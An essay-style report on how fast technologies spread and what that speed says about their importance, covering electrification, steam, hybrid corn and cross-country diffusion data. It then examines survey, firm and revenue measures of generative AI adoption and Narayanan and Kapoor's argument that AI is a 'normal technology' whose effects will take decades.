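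Much else changed after the First World War, so the timing does not prove that electricity caused the boom of the 1920s. But productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect if the cause was a technology they all used.

### When adoption pays

A simple rule can describe both the farmers who hurried and the factory owners who waited. A firm adopts a technology when

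G > P + R

G is the total gain the firm expects, P is the price of the technology, and R is the cost of reorganising, including new skills and any other equipment the firm needs. R makes up most of what economists call *complementary investment*. Griliches's farmers differed mainly in G, because anyone who could plant ordinary corn could plant hybrid corn. For the factory owners, R was often the obstacle.

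Suppose a workshop is considering two purchases.

| | Better drill | Electric drive |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Price (P) | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of reorganising (R) | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Gain minus costs | +$5,000 | −$30,000 |

The workshop buys the drill now. If the combined costs of electric drive fall by $6,000 a year, it will not be worth its cost for another five years, although its gain is ten times as large. The wait could also end suddenly if the building wears out after three years. The owner would then have to pay for a new one anyway, and designing it around electric motors may add only $10,000. Electric drive would then cost at most $50,000 and bring $100,000. Many factories could therefore convert at about the same time without any recent improvement in the technology.

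A more general technology tends to have both a larger G and a larger R, because it affects more of what a firm does. Whether it spreads sooner or later than a narrow one depends on whether G or R increases more. Mansfield's machines were narrow enough that R was mostly the cost of installing them, so his results do not settle the question for electricity.

The rule also shows why a larger gain need not produce a steeper adoption curve. Firms differ, so they cross the threshold at different times. Suppose the gains of different firms follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and P + R falls by c dollars a year. The firms with the most to gain adopt first, and the share of adopters traces an S. The time from 10% to 90% adoption is

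T ≈ 2.56 × s / c

The average gain does not appear in this formula. If s is $20,000 and c is $6,000, the transition takes about eight and a half years whether the average firm gains $50,000 or $500,000. A larger average gain makes adoption start earlier but does not make the curve steeper.

This is an example of a rank model, in which the S-shaped adoption curve comes from differences among users. In an epidemic model, it comes from users learning about the technology from one another. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a review by the World Intellectual Property Organization economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, makes this distinction. Griliches found steeper curves where farmers gained more. Differences among farmers would not produce that result by themselves, but farmers learning faster from a more obvious success could explain it.

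### Comparisons across many technologies

Diego Comin and colleagues have compared many technologies using national records that go back two centuries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner.

Fink and his colleagues have extended this work to 31 technologies. They estimate how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention (the *adoption lag*) and how intensively the country then uses it. The table shows some of their averages.

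| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies, as a share of that in advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 76% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
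| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The lags show no obvious ranking by importance. Cars arrived ten years sooner than electricity, and kidney transplants 42 years sooner than solar power, although the inventions in each pair date from about the same time. This comparison is informal because none of these economists scored the technologies for importance, and the estimates for different technologies come from different sets of countries. The date of invention predicts the lag much better. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was about 1.1% shorter, which adds up to a two-thirds reduction over a century.

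The shortest lags are partly a result of how Fink and colleagues measured them. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but electric cars from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973. They also measure 4G by the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. This is closer to deployment than to adoption, and it makes the 135% in the last column less impressive. Finally, the data end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 cannot have a lag of forty years, and countries that will get it late are not yet in the average.

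Getting a technology early also doesn't guarantee that a country will use it heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separated the timing of arrival from the amount of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. In its plots of telephone lines relative to national income, the curves for different countries have nearly the same shape. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country used them less after they arrived.

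Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in technology produced about three-quarters of this widening of the income gap. Late arrival explained a significant part of it in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use was the cause in the twentieth.

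Comin and Mestieri's link from technology to income depends on their model, and they do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Fink and his colleagues find the same divergence for technologies invented before 1990, but convergence for later ones. However, all their later technologies are mobile networks, which they measure by coverage. An earlier comparison by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, depends less on recent mobile networks. They found that gaps between countries in adoption levels closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

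Sue Bowden and Avner Offer, in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994), found that radio and television entered American and British homes faster than labour-saving appliances such as washing machines, even though a washing machine saves hours of heavy work every week. Installation costs explain part of the difference, since a radio needs only a socket and a washing machine also needs water and drainage. But Bowden and Offer concluded that people cared more about enjoying their free time than about having more of it. If they were right, hours saved are a poor measure of what an appliance was worth to its buyers, and television may have spread quickly because it benefited them a great deal.

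### Steam and the late payoff

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the British economy gained very little from it for sixty years. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the annual growth of output per worker. The figures below come from his 2003 paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker (stationary engines), % a year | Contribution of stationary engines, percentage points a year | Contribution of railways, percentage points a year |
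|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 | – |
| 1800–30 | 3.9 | 0.02 | – |
| 1830–50 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Britain's steam horsepower grew at about the same rate throughout, while the contribution of stationary engines to growth rose fourteenfold. Growth of 4% a year matters little when there are few engines to begin with. In 1830, Britain had only 160,000 steam horsepower, no more than it got from water. By 1907, it had almost 10 million.

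Steam was slow to spread largely because early engines were expensive to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Engines burned less coal once engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. A shortage of capital may also have slowed steam's spread. The Economist's *The AI boom* (2023) cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that productivity rose slowly in industrialising Britain until capitalists had reinvested enough of their profits in plants and machines.

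Railways spread much faster than stationary steam engines. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Railways also contributed more than stationary engines did in both periods between 1830 and 1870. Steam's contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's patent but as little as 20 years after the first major railway opened, so its measured speed depends on which starting point one uses.

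Crafts leaves out benefits that steam brought to other industries, so his figures may understate its importance, especially after 1850. But using the same method, he finds that computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period. Solow was complaining at the time that he could not see computers in the statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers.

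Some of the delay before a technology pays off may be a measurement error. Productivity dips early in the J-curve because the accounts omit what a firm gains by reorganising, so the dip is deeper for technologies that need more reorganisation. In the workshop example, if the accounts record none of R as investment, the drill makes the firm look $1,000 worse off in the year it adopts, while electric drive, the more valuable technology, makes it look $90,000 worse off.

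The J-curve does not explain every slowdown that follows an invention. The Economist notes that American productivity growth slowed between 1888 and 1907, although engineers had made the key advances in electricity before 1880. Most of that slowdown probably had causes other than the J-curve. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, so few factories can have been reorganising around them.

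People who expect a late payoff from AI usually cite electrification as a precedent. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, agrees that it is a good one but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. One is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which he says radical new technologies did not drive. The other is the information technology boom, which arrived in the 1990s after a long wait and faded in the 2000s, after about ten years.

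The postwar boom shows why it is hard to infer a technology's importance from the growth that accompanies it. Gordon argues that industry was still exploiting electricity and the internal combustion engine, which were by then more than half a century old. If he is right, the largest effects of electricity came long after it had finished spreading through factories, and no one could have predicted them from its adoption curve. Otherwise, productivity can grow very fast for reasons that have little to do with any major invention.

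The information technology boom shows that a long wait for a technology's benefits does not guarantee that they will last. Like electricity, computers were in wide use for decades while economic statistics remained disappointing, and then the payoff came. In 2003, Crafts still thought it was too early to say whether their total effect would exceed that of steam, because nobody knew how long the boom would last. The gains turned out not to last as long as electricity's had.

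### How well speed predicts importance

How fast technologies spread is a reasonable guide to how much people gain from them when each requires about equally little change. Speed helped to distinguish good corn country from bad, and more profitable machines from less profitable ones in the same few industries. It is a poor guide when one technology fits into existing work and another requires a new building, because a slow start may then reflect either a small gain or a large cost of reorganising. Telling which requires looking at what adopters gain and spend. Speed is an even worse guide across centuries, because nearly all technologies now spread faster than they used to.

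All of this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. Mansfield chose important innovations, and Fink and his colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries use widely. Researchers rarely collect long-run data on machines that a few hundred firms bought and then abandoned.

Leaving out slow technologies that failed can reverse the apparent relationship between speed and importance. Suppose that 10 of the 40 technologies that spread quickly turn out to be important (25%), as do 10 of the 100 that spread slowly (10%). If people remember all 40 quick ones because they were widely used, but forget the 90 unimportant slow ones, then every slow technology they remember is important, compared with only 25% of the quick ones. Someone who defends a slow technology by citing electricity is leaving out the slow technologies that people have forgotten.

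## How fast is AI spreading, and by which measure?

In August 2024, about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, which produces text or images on request. It assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of Americans' work hours. Both figures come from a survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The first figure makes AI look like one of the fastest-spreading technologies ever. Narayanan showed the two figures together in the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed".

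Any estimate of how fast AI is spreading depends on whether one counts people, firms, tasks or hours, and on how much someone must use AI to count as a user. A claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies also depends on which technologies one compares it with and what starting date one chooses for each.

### From people to hours

Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online and weighted the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey. They asked workers on how many days in the past week they had used generative AI for their jobs, and whether they had used it on those days for up to 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour, or more than an hour. These ranges give a lowest and a highest possible number of hours for each person.

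A person who works eight hours a day, five days a week, might use AI on some but not all of those days, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That is at least 15 minutes on one day, or 0.6% of the week's work hours, and at most 59 minutes on each of four days, or 9.8%. The researchers added up the lower and upper bounds for all workers, counting zero for the 76% who had not used AI at work that week, and got a range of 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

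Those zeros are the main reason the total is so small. If the other 24% worked average hours, AI assisted 2% to 15% of their work time, or between 50 minutes and nearly six hours of a 40-hour week.

To estimate the effect on productivity, the researchers also needed a gain per use. Five studies had found that AI raised output on particular tasks by 14%, 25%, 26%, 40% and 56%, and they took a middle value of about 25%. The rest is a multiplication:

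Productivity gain = share of hours assisted × gain in those hours

At the lower bound, AI assists 0.5% of work hours, and if people get 25% more done in those hours, overall productivity rises by 0.125%. At the upper bound of 3.5%, it rises by 0.875%, because people get as much done in 35 of every 1,000 hours as they used to in almost 44. This is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which would grow further only if people used AI more or gained more from each use.

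The result depends as much on the gain per use as on the hours. With the lowest of the five estimates of that gain, the upper bound falls to about 0.5%, and with the highest it rises to about 2%. Bick and his colleagues called the calculation extremely speculative. People probably started with the tasks where AI helps most, so later hours of use may bring smaller gains, although the technology may also improve.

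Bick and colleagues later asked workers how much longer the week's work would have taken without AI. In their February 2025 revision, they report that people who used AI at work saved 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. From this they estimate a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, which is above their original range. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the executives surveyed by Meyer and colleagues seem to have overestimated productivity.

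*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, also revised its earlier figures for late 2024 upward. It now estimates that 45% of adults used generative AI and that the technology assisted between 1% and 7% of hours. Critics who still quote 0.5% to 3.5% of hours are using the earlier estimate.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows the share of adults using generative AI rising from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest survey. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three more series from the same survey. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, the share of work hours it assisted from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share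 of hours it saved from 1.6% to 2.2%.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* reports the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds, according to its notes. On the consistent series, assisted hours rose by about half in less than two years. Comparing 6.3% with 2%, the midpoint of the original 0.5–3.5% range, would wrongly suggest that they tripled.

If AI still raises output by 25% in each hour it is used, using it for 6.3% of work hours implies a productivity gain of about 1.6%. Workers' own estimates imply a larger gain. They reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of AI use at the start of the period and 21 minutes at the end, so the increase in total time saved came from people using AI more. These figures are weak evidence about whether AI became more useful, because the estimates are rough and later adopters may have had less to gain than the first ones.

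### Firms and tasks

AI looks much less widespread when one counts firms rather than workers. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that said they used AI rose from 3.7% in December 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. In August 2024, 28% of workers surveyed by Bick and his colleagues said they used generative AI for their jobs.

Part of the gap arises because firms differ in size. Suppose an economy has one firm with 910 employees and nine firms with 10 each. If only the large firm adopts AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but they employ 91% of workers. Large American firms use AI more than small ones, but Bick and colleagues found the difference far too small to explain the gap. They concluded that people were using AI at firms that had not officially adopted it. In their revision they quote Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who remembers the same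 thing happening in the early 2010s, when employees who disliked their company's software signed up for Box on their own.

Adoption as measured by the firm survey has since risen quickly. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The share had grown by 68% in the year to September, but the Census Bureau changed its question in November, so the two figures are not part of one continuous series. The wording of the question can change a firm's answer. A furniture maker whose staff write emails with a chatbot could truthfully say it doesn't use AI to make furniture, but would answer yes if asked whether anyone in the business uses it.

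Allen puts individuals' use of AI at work at about 41% in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the survey's researchers, puts it at 33% in August 2024. AI use was therefore growing at a much faster rate among firms than among workers but was still far lower, so a headline could accurately describe firms as ahead or behind, depending on the measure.

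*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind that summary, counted the tasks for which workers use AI. The government's occupational database lists roughly 2,000 work activities, too many to ask each person about, so the researchers showed each worker the ten most important ones for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used AI. Nearly 14,000 people answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

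The researchers call the resulting pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%. The highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Yet 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI for something, so people in high-adoption jobs must be using it for different parts of their work.

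People who use AI for only a few tasks today may use it for more later. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between people doing similar work. The researchers think that learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to try for the next. If so, use per person should keep growing after the number of users levels off.

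Researchers have sorted company records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into the same government list of tasks. Bick and colleagues compared the results with their survey and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. They attribute much of the disagreement to the software that classifies the chats, which usually has the text but not the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks for help tightening a clause in a contract, the software may record the task as editing a document, when the official task is drafting legal documents. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", which the official list includes among the activities of only 2.4% of workers.

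The chat records are better evidence about basic activities, such as writing, than about particular jobs. They also contain nothing about people who do not use AI, so they cannot be used to calculate an adoption rate.

The table sets the main American measures side by side.

| What one counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 62% | May 2026 | FRED |
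| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Firms that use AI | About 18% | End of 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | First half of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Tasks for which more than half of the people doing them use it | Under 3% | August 2025 to May 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
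| Work hours that it saves | 2.2% | First half of 2026 | The FRED Blog |

### Who counts as a user

The threshold for counting someone as a user can matter as much as the unit. In the original August 2024 results, 39% of adults used generative AI, 32% had used it in the past week and 11% had used it every day that week.

Estimates for doctors differ even more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study from about the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. (The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group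 behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans and transforms the world.) Bick and his colleagues found that 28% of health practitioners, many of whom are not doctors, used generative AI at work for any purpose in August 2024.

The AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Bick and his colleagues put adoption at 20% among legal and social service workers in 2024. That group is also broader, but a profession rarely quadruples its use of anything within a year, so I expect changes in the sample or the question explain part of the increase.

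Surveys from 2026 also disagree. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use among American adults rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. Edison Research found it hard to think of a recent technology that had grown as much so quickly. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) gives the sample sizes as 991 and 1,030. For simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise. But the survey by Bick and his colleagues, with about 5,000 people in each round, shows a rise of only 4 points over the same three months. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a lower figure for any use than Edison Research does for weekly use.

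One survey can find more AI users than another but fewer frequent users. Stockton, in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, reports that half of the employees in a Gallup poll used AI at work in the first quarter of 2026, and 28% used it daily or weekly. A few months later, Bick and his colleagues found fewer users (45%), but more who had used it in the past week (39%).

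### Computers, the internet and the starting date

To compare generative AI with older technologies, Bick and his colleagues measured the time since each one's first mass-market product. For the personal computer (PC), they started from the IBM PC of August 1981. For the internet, they started from April 1995, when the US government retired its own network and opened the way to commercial traffic. For generative AI, they started from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

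Counting from those dates, generative AI reached 39% of adults in its second year, by the original estimate. The internet reached 20% in its second year, and PCs reached 20% in their third. The internet figure covers people of all ages, which probably makes it a little low by comparison. Most of AI's lead over the PC came from use at home. At work, 28% of people used generative AI after two years, and 25% used a computer after three.

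The lead has since grown. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, Allen's figure for work use was 41%, compared with 25% for computers at the same point. By May 2026, after three and a half years, 62% of adults used generative AI for some purpose. The internet took about six years to reach 60%, and PCs were just short of 70% after 22 years.

The size of AI's lead depends on the starting date. Fink and his colleagues date the PC to 1973 and the internet to 1983, so they took 11 and 14 years to reach a fifth of Americans. A comparable date for generative AI might be 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses. Counted from 2017, AI took seven years to reach 45% and is still ahead. Counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s, it would be the slowest of the three. The first mass-market product is the most sensible starting point for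 studying how users behave, since most people had nothing to adopt before then.

Even with the right dates, the comparison is between different kinds of decision. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine. ChatGPT has a free version, and it arrived when most people already owned a device that could run it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison doesn't account for this difference in cost or for how many hours people spend using each technology. Under the rule that firms and people adopt a technology when the gain exceeds the price plus the cost of reorganising, a small gain is enough for someone to try a free chatbot. A new user has therefore shown only that the chatbot seemed worth a few minutes, whereas someone who bought a PC had shown that it was worth at least its price to them.

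Another way to judge the speed is with Griliches's logistic curve. If everyone will eventually use generative AI, the rise from 44.6% to 61.8% in 21 months implies a speed coefficient of about 0.40 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 11 years. Hybrid corn took less than nine years in Alabama and about thirteen in Tennessee.

But extending the same curve backwards puts 10% adoption in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Assuming a ceiling of 80% only moves the date to spring 2020. A single logistic curve therefore fits badly, because generative AI must have spread much faster in its first two years than it has since. A forecast based on those two years would have predicted far more users than there are now.

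### The first 100 million users

Narayanan and Kapoor say they see a fast start followed by slower growth in ChatGPT's numbers. They say a widely shared chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months is perhaps the most misleading evidence for rapid adoption.

The chart compares ChatGPT with products that had reasons to grow slowly. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a user's friends join, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. Spotify at first required an invitation. Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. Narayanan and Kapoor are more impressed by Instagram, which reached a million users in two and a half months in 2010, when it ran only on iPhones and phone connections were much slower.

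Pokémon Go and Threads also started as fast as ChatGPT or faster, though Threads could draw on Instagram's existing users. Threads later disappointed, which shows that two months of growth is weak evidence that people will keep using a product, let alone that they will change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which means its growth fell from about 50 million users a month in the first two months to about 8 million. Bick and colleagues cite a company figure of more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. That growth is still large, though much slower than at first.

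The criticism discredits the chart but does not settle how fast AI is spreading. Bick and his colleagues surveyed a cross-section of adults about their AI use nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, rather than counting sign-ups during a burst of publicity. The share of adults who use AI has risen in every quarter since. If most people had tried AI out of curiosity and then dropped it, that share should have started to fall.

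Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, but that figure has been out of date since the release of GPT-5. Daily use was also a strict measure. If each person who used a thinking model did so once a week, 1% a day would amount to 7% of users over the week, which is still low but is weaker evidence that almost nobody wanted the capability.

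### Revenue and the feeling of speed

In response to the low figures for hours, the AI Futures Project doubts that time spent is a good measure of how much a technology matters, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests that the simplest measure might be how much users are willing to pay, which it describes as "expanding historically quickly".

Revenue reflects how much people pay for AI, which a count of users misses. A million programmers who each pay $200 a month bring in as much as ten million people who each pay $20, and a hundred million people on a free plan bring in no subscription revenue. Revenue is also evidence that people are not only playing with AI, because few customers keep paying for a novelty.

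Revenue is still an imperfect measure of adoption. If a company halves its price and its customers use twice as much, revenue stays the same. Many business customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, so a model that reasons at greater length can raise the bill even if nobody asks it more questions. Revenue also omits most of the value to people who pay nothing, which is why Collis and Brynjolfsson asked users how much they would need to be paid to give AI up. A company that sells software online can take money from customers around the world within days, while a carmaker has to build factories first. A record for revenue growth therefore has the same weakness as the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, unless the older companies in the comparison could have grown as easily.

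Rapid growth in spending is therefore good evidence that some customers value AI highly and use it more. It doesn't show how many such customers there are, or whether they have reorganised their work around AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels as if it is arriving faster than the PC or the internet did. At first they attributed this to a cognitive bias that makes the change people are living through always seem larger than the ones they have already absorbed. They now think the bias explains only a small part of the feeling, and that instant deployment matters more. Going without AI has become "somewhat of an active choice", which people face again with each new use. They think people decide against using AI most of the time. The task survey is consistent with this, since for more than 97% of tasks, at least half of the people who do them do not regularly use AI.

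## What does the claim that AI is normal technology say?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not base their forecast of slow change on adoption figures alone. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if AI itself improved very fast. They make the argument over many pages, but it comes down to six steps:

1. AI helps or harms people mainly when somebody uses it, rather than when researchers develop it.
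2. Before a new AI method has large effects, companies must build products with it, people must learn to use those products, and organisations and laws must adapt.
3. Each of these stages takes time, for reasons such as safety, habit and regulation.
4. Better AI methods do not remove the limits on the later stages.
5. With electricity, computers and the internet, the later stages took decades.
6. So AI's large effects on the economy and society will also take decades.

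The first four steps imply only that there will be a delay, and all four could be true even if it lasted three years. The estimate of decades comes from comparing AI with earlier technologies. That comparison is disputable because newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did.

### Limits on methods and products

Research on AI methods also has speed limits. Researchers tend to crowd into popular ideas. For example, most of the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's language models, for decades. The number of AI papers now doubles in less than two years, but more papers may not mean more new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor think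 their own argument holds even without these limits, however fast the methods improve.

Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and engineers used the better data from that driving to improve the software. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving developers could add in each round.

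Suppose both systems needed 20 rounds of practice and correction. The process would take a little over three hours if each round took ten minutes, but 20 years if each took a year. A better learning method can shorten the process a great deal and still leave it slow. If it needed only ten rounds, the car developers would still need ten years. Realistic simulation could shorten each round, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor restrict this part of their argument to uses that are hard to simulate. They accept that some products have become easy to build, such as translation apps, which are almost trivial to develop with a large language model.

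Another obstacle is that organisations do not write down much of what they know. A developer cannot learn from documents how the nurses on a particular ward really divide up their work. Developers may therefore have to repeat the cycle of trying, failing and correcting in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules can stop them from pooling what they learn.

Products also need a lot of ordinary programming. The systems that recommend posts on social media use general machine learning methods, but programmers still had to write about a million lines of code around them. This limit may be weakening. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $917. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long,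 and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Cheap code would remove one obstacle to turning a method into a product, though developers would still have to find out how the ward works.

### Safety in high-stakes uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety slows diffusion is a list they had compiled of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an organisation predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, and uses the predictions to make decisions about them. For example, courts predict crime, and welfare agencies predict child maltreatment. Such tools are common, but most use simple, decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex models are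 rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the design behind ChatGPT. They conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are harder to test.

The lag could have another cause. If a newer method predicted crime hardly better than regression does, a court would have little reason to pay for it, even if it were safe. The list shows that organisations have kept the old methods, but not why, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on the reasons.

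Their example of what can go wrong is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for medical records, found the tool accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that gave the tool only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found it no more accurate than a coin toss.

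The sepsis tool gives hospitals a good reason to adopt complex models slowly, but it is poor evidence that they do. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor cite supervision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, as one way governments enforce the safety limit, but the tool did not have to pass an FDA review.

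Regulators sometimes limit a technology only after it has caused harm. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices suddenly collapsed, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise. Their forecast of slow diffusion therefore depends partly on governments doing so.

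### Early adoption and adaptation

Even a free and harmless product takes time to spread, because people have to change how they work and learn what to watch out for. As an example, Narayanan and Kapoor note that many Americans use generative AI, but it assists only a small share of work hours. AI companies have begun to tackle this stage directly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Some of these engineers have worked with farmers on a system that gives advice about applying pesticide.

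Adaptation is harder to speed up because no single user can bring it about. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. They think nobody can predict when an institution like this will reform, whereas users' habits change slowly but predictably.

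Adopting AI can also bring less benefit than expected. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to file twice as many documents, the other side may have to do the same, and neither ends up better off. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of arms race in legal services and scientific research. Their point is about how much AI matters as well as how fast it spreads, since everyone could adopt a tool quickly and still gain little.

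*AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) uses the example of a medical researcher to show why more capable AI would not remove the later limits. Part of this job is running experiments on people. If society does not allow AI to run large medical experiments, AI cannot do the whole job, however capable it is.

This argument works for limits that people deliberately impose, but many bottlenecks are work that somebody has to do. A firm that reorganises around AI has to write new procedures, move its records and retrain its staff, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that. It would then reduce the cost of reorganising as well as increase the gain from adopting AI. A reader commenting in German on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked what happens if AI reduces the organisational bottlenecks on which the forecast relies. The argument that capable AI will have slow effects is therefore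 stronger where a law or a human decision holds AI back than where the obstacle is administrative work.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor present the statement that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The table sorts their main claims by kind and by whether they concern speed, significance or control.

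| Claim | Kind | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool, not a humanlike intelligence | Description | Control |
| Its large effects will take decades | Prediction | Speed |
| It will eventually change work profoundly | Prediction | Significance |
| People can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs | Prediction | Control |
| Governments should make society more resilient, rather than restrict AI drastically | Prescription | Control |

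A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, AI could be a tool today and become something else later. oliviahelens rejects the description but thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct, because if AI is an abnormal technology, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences.

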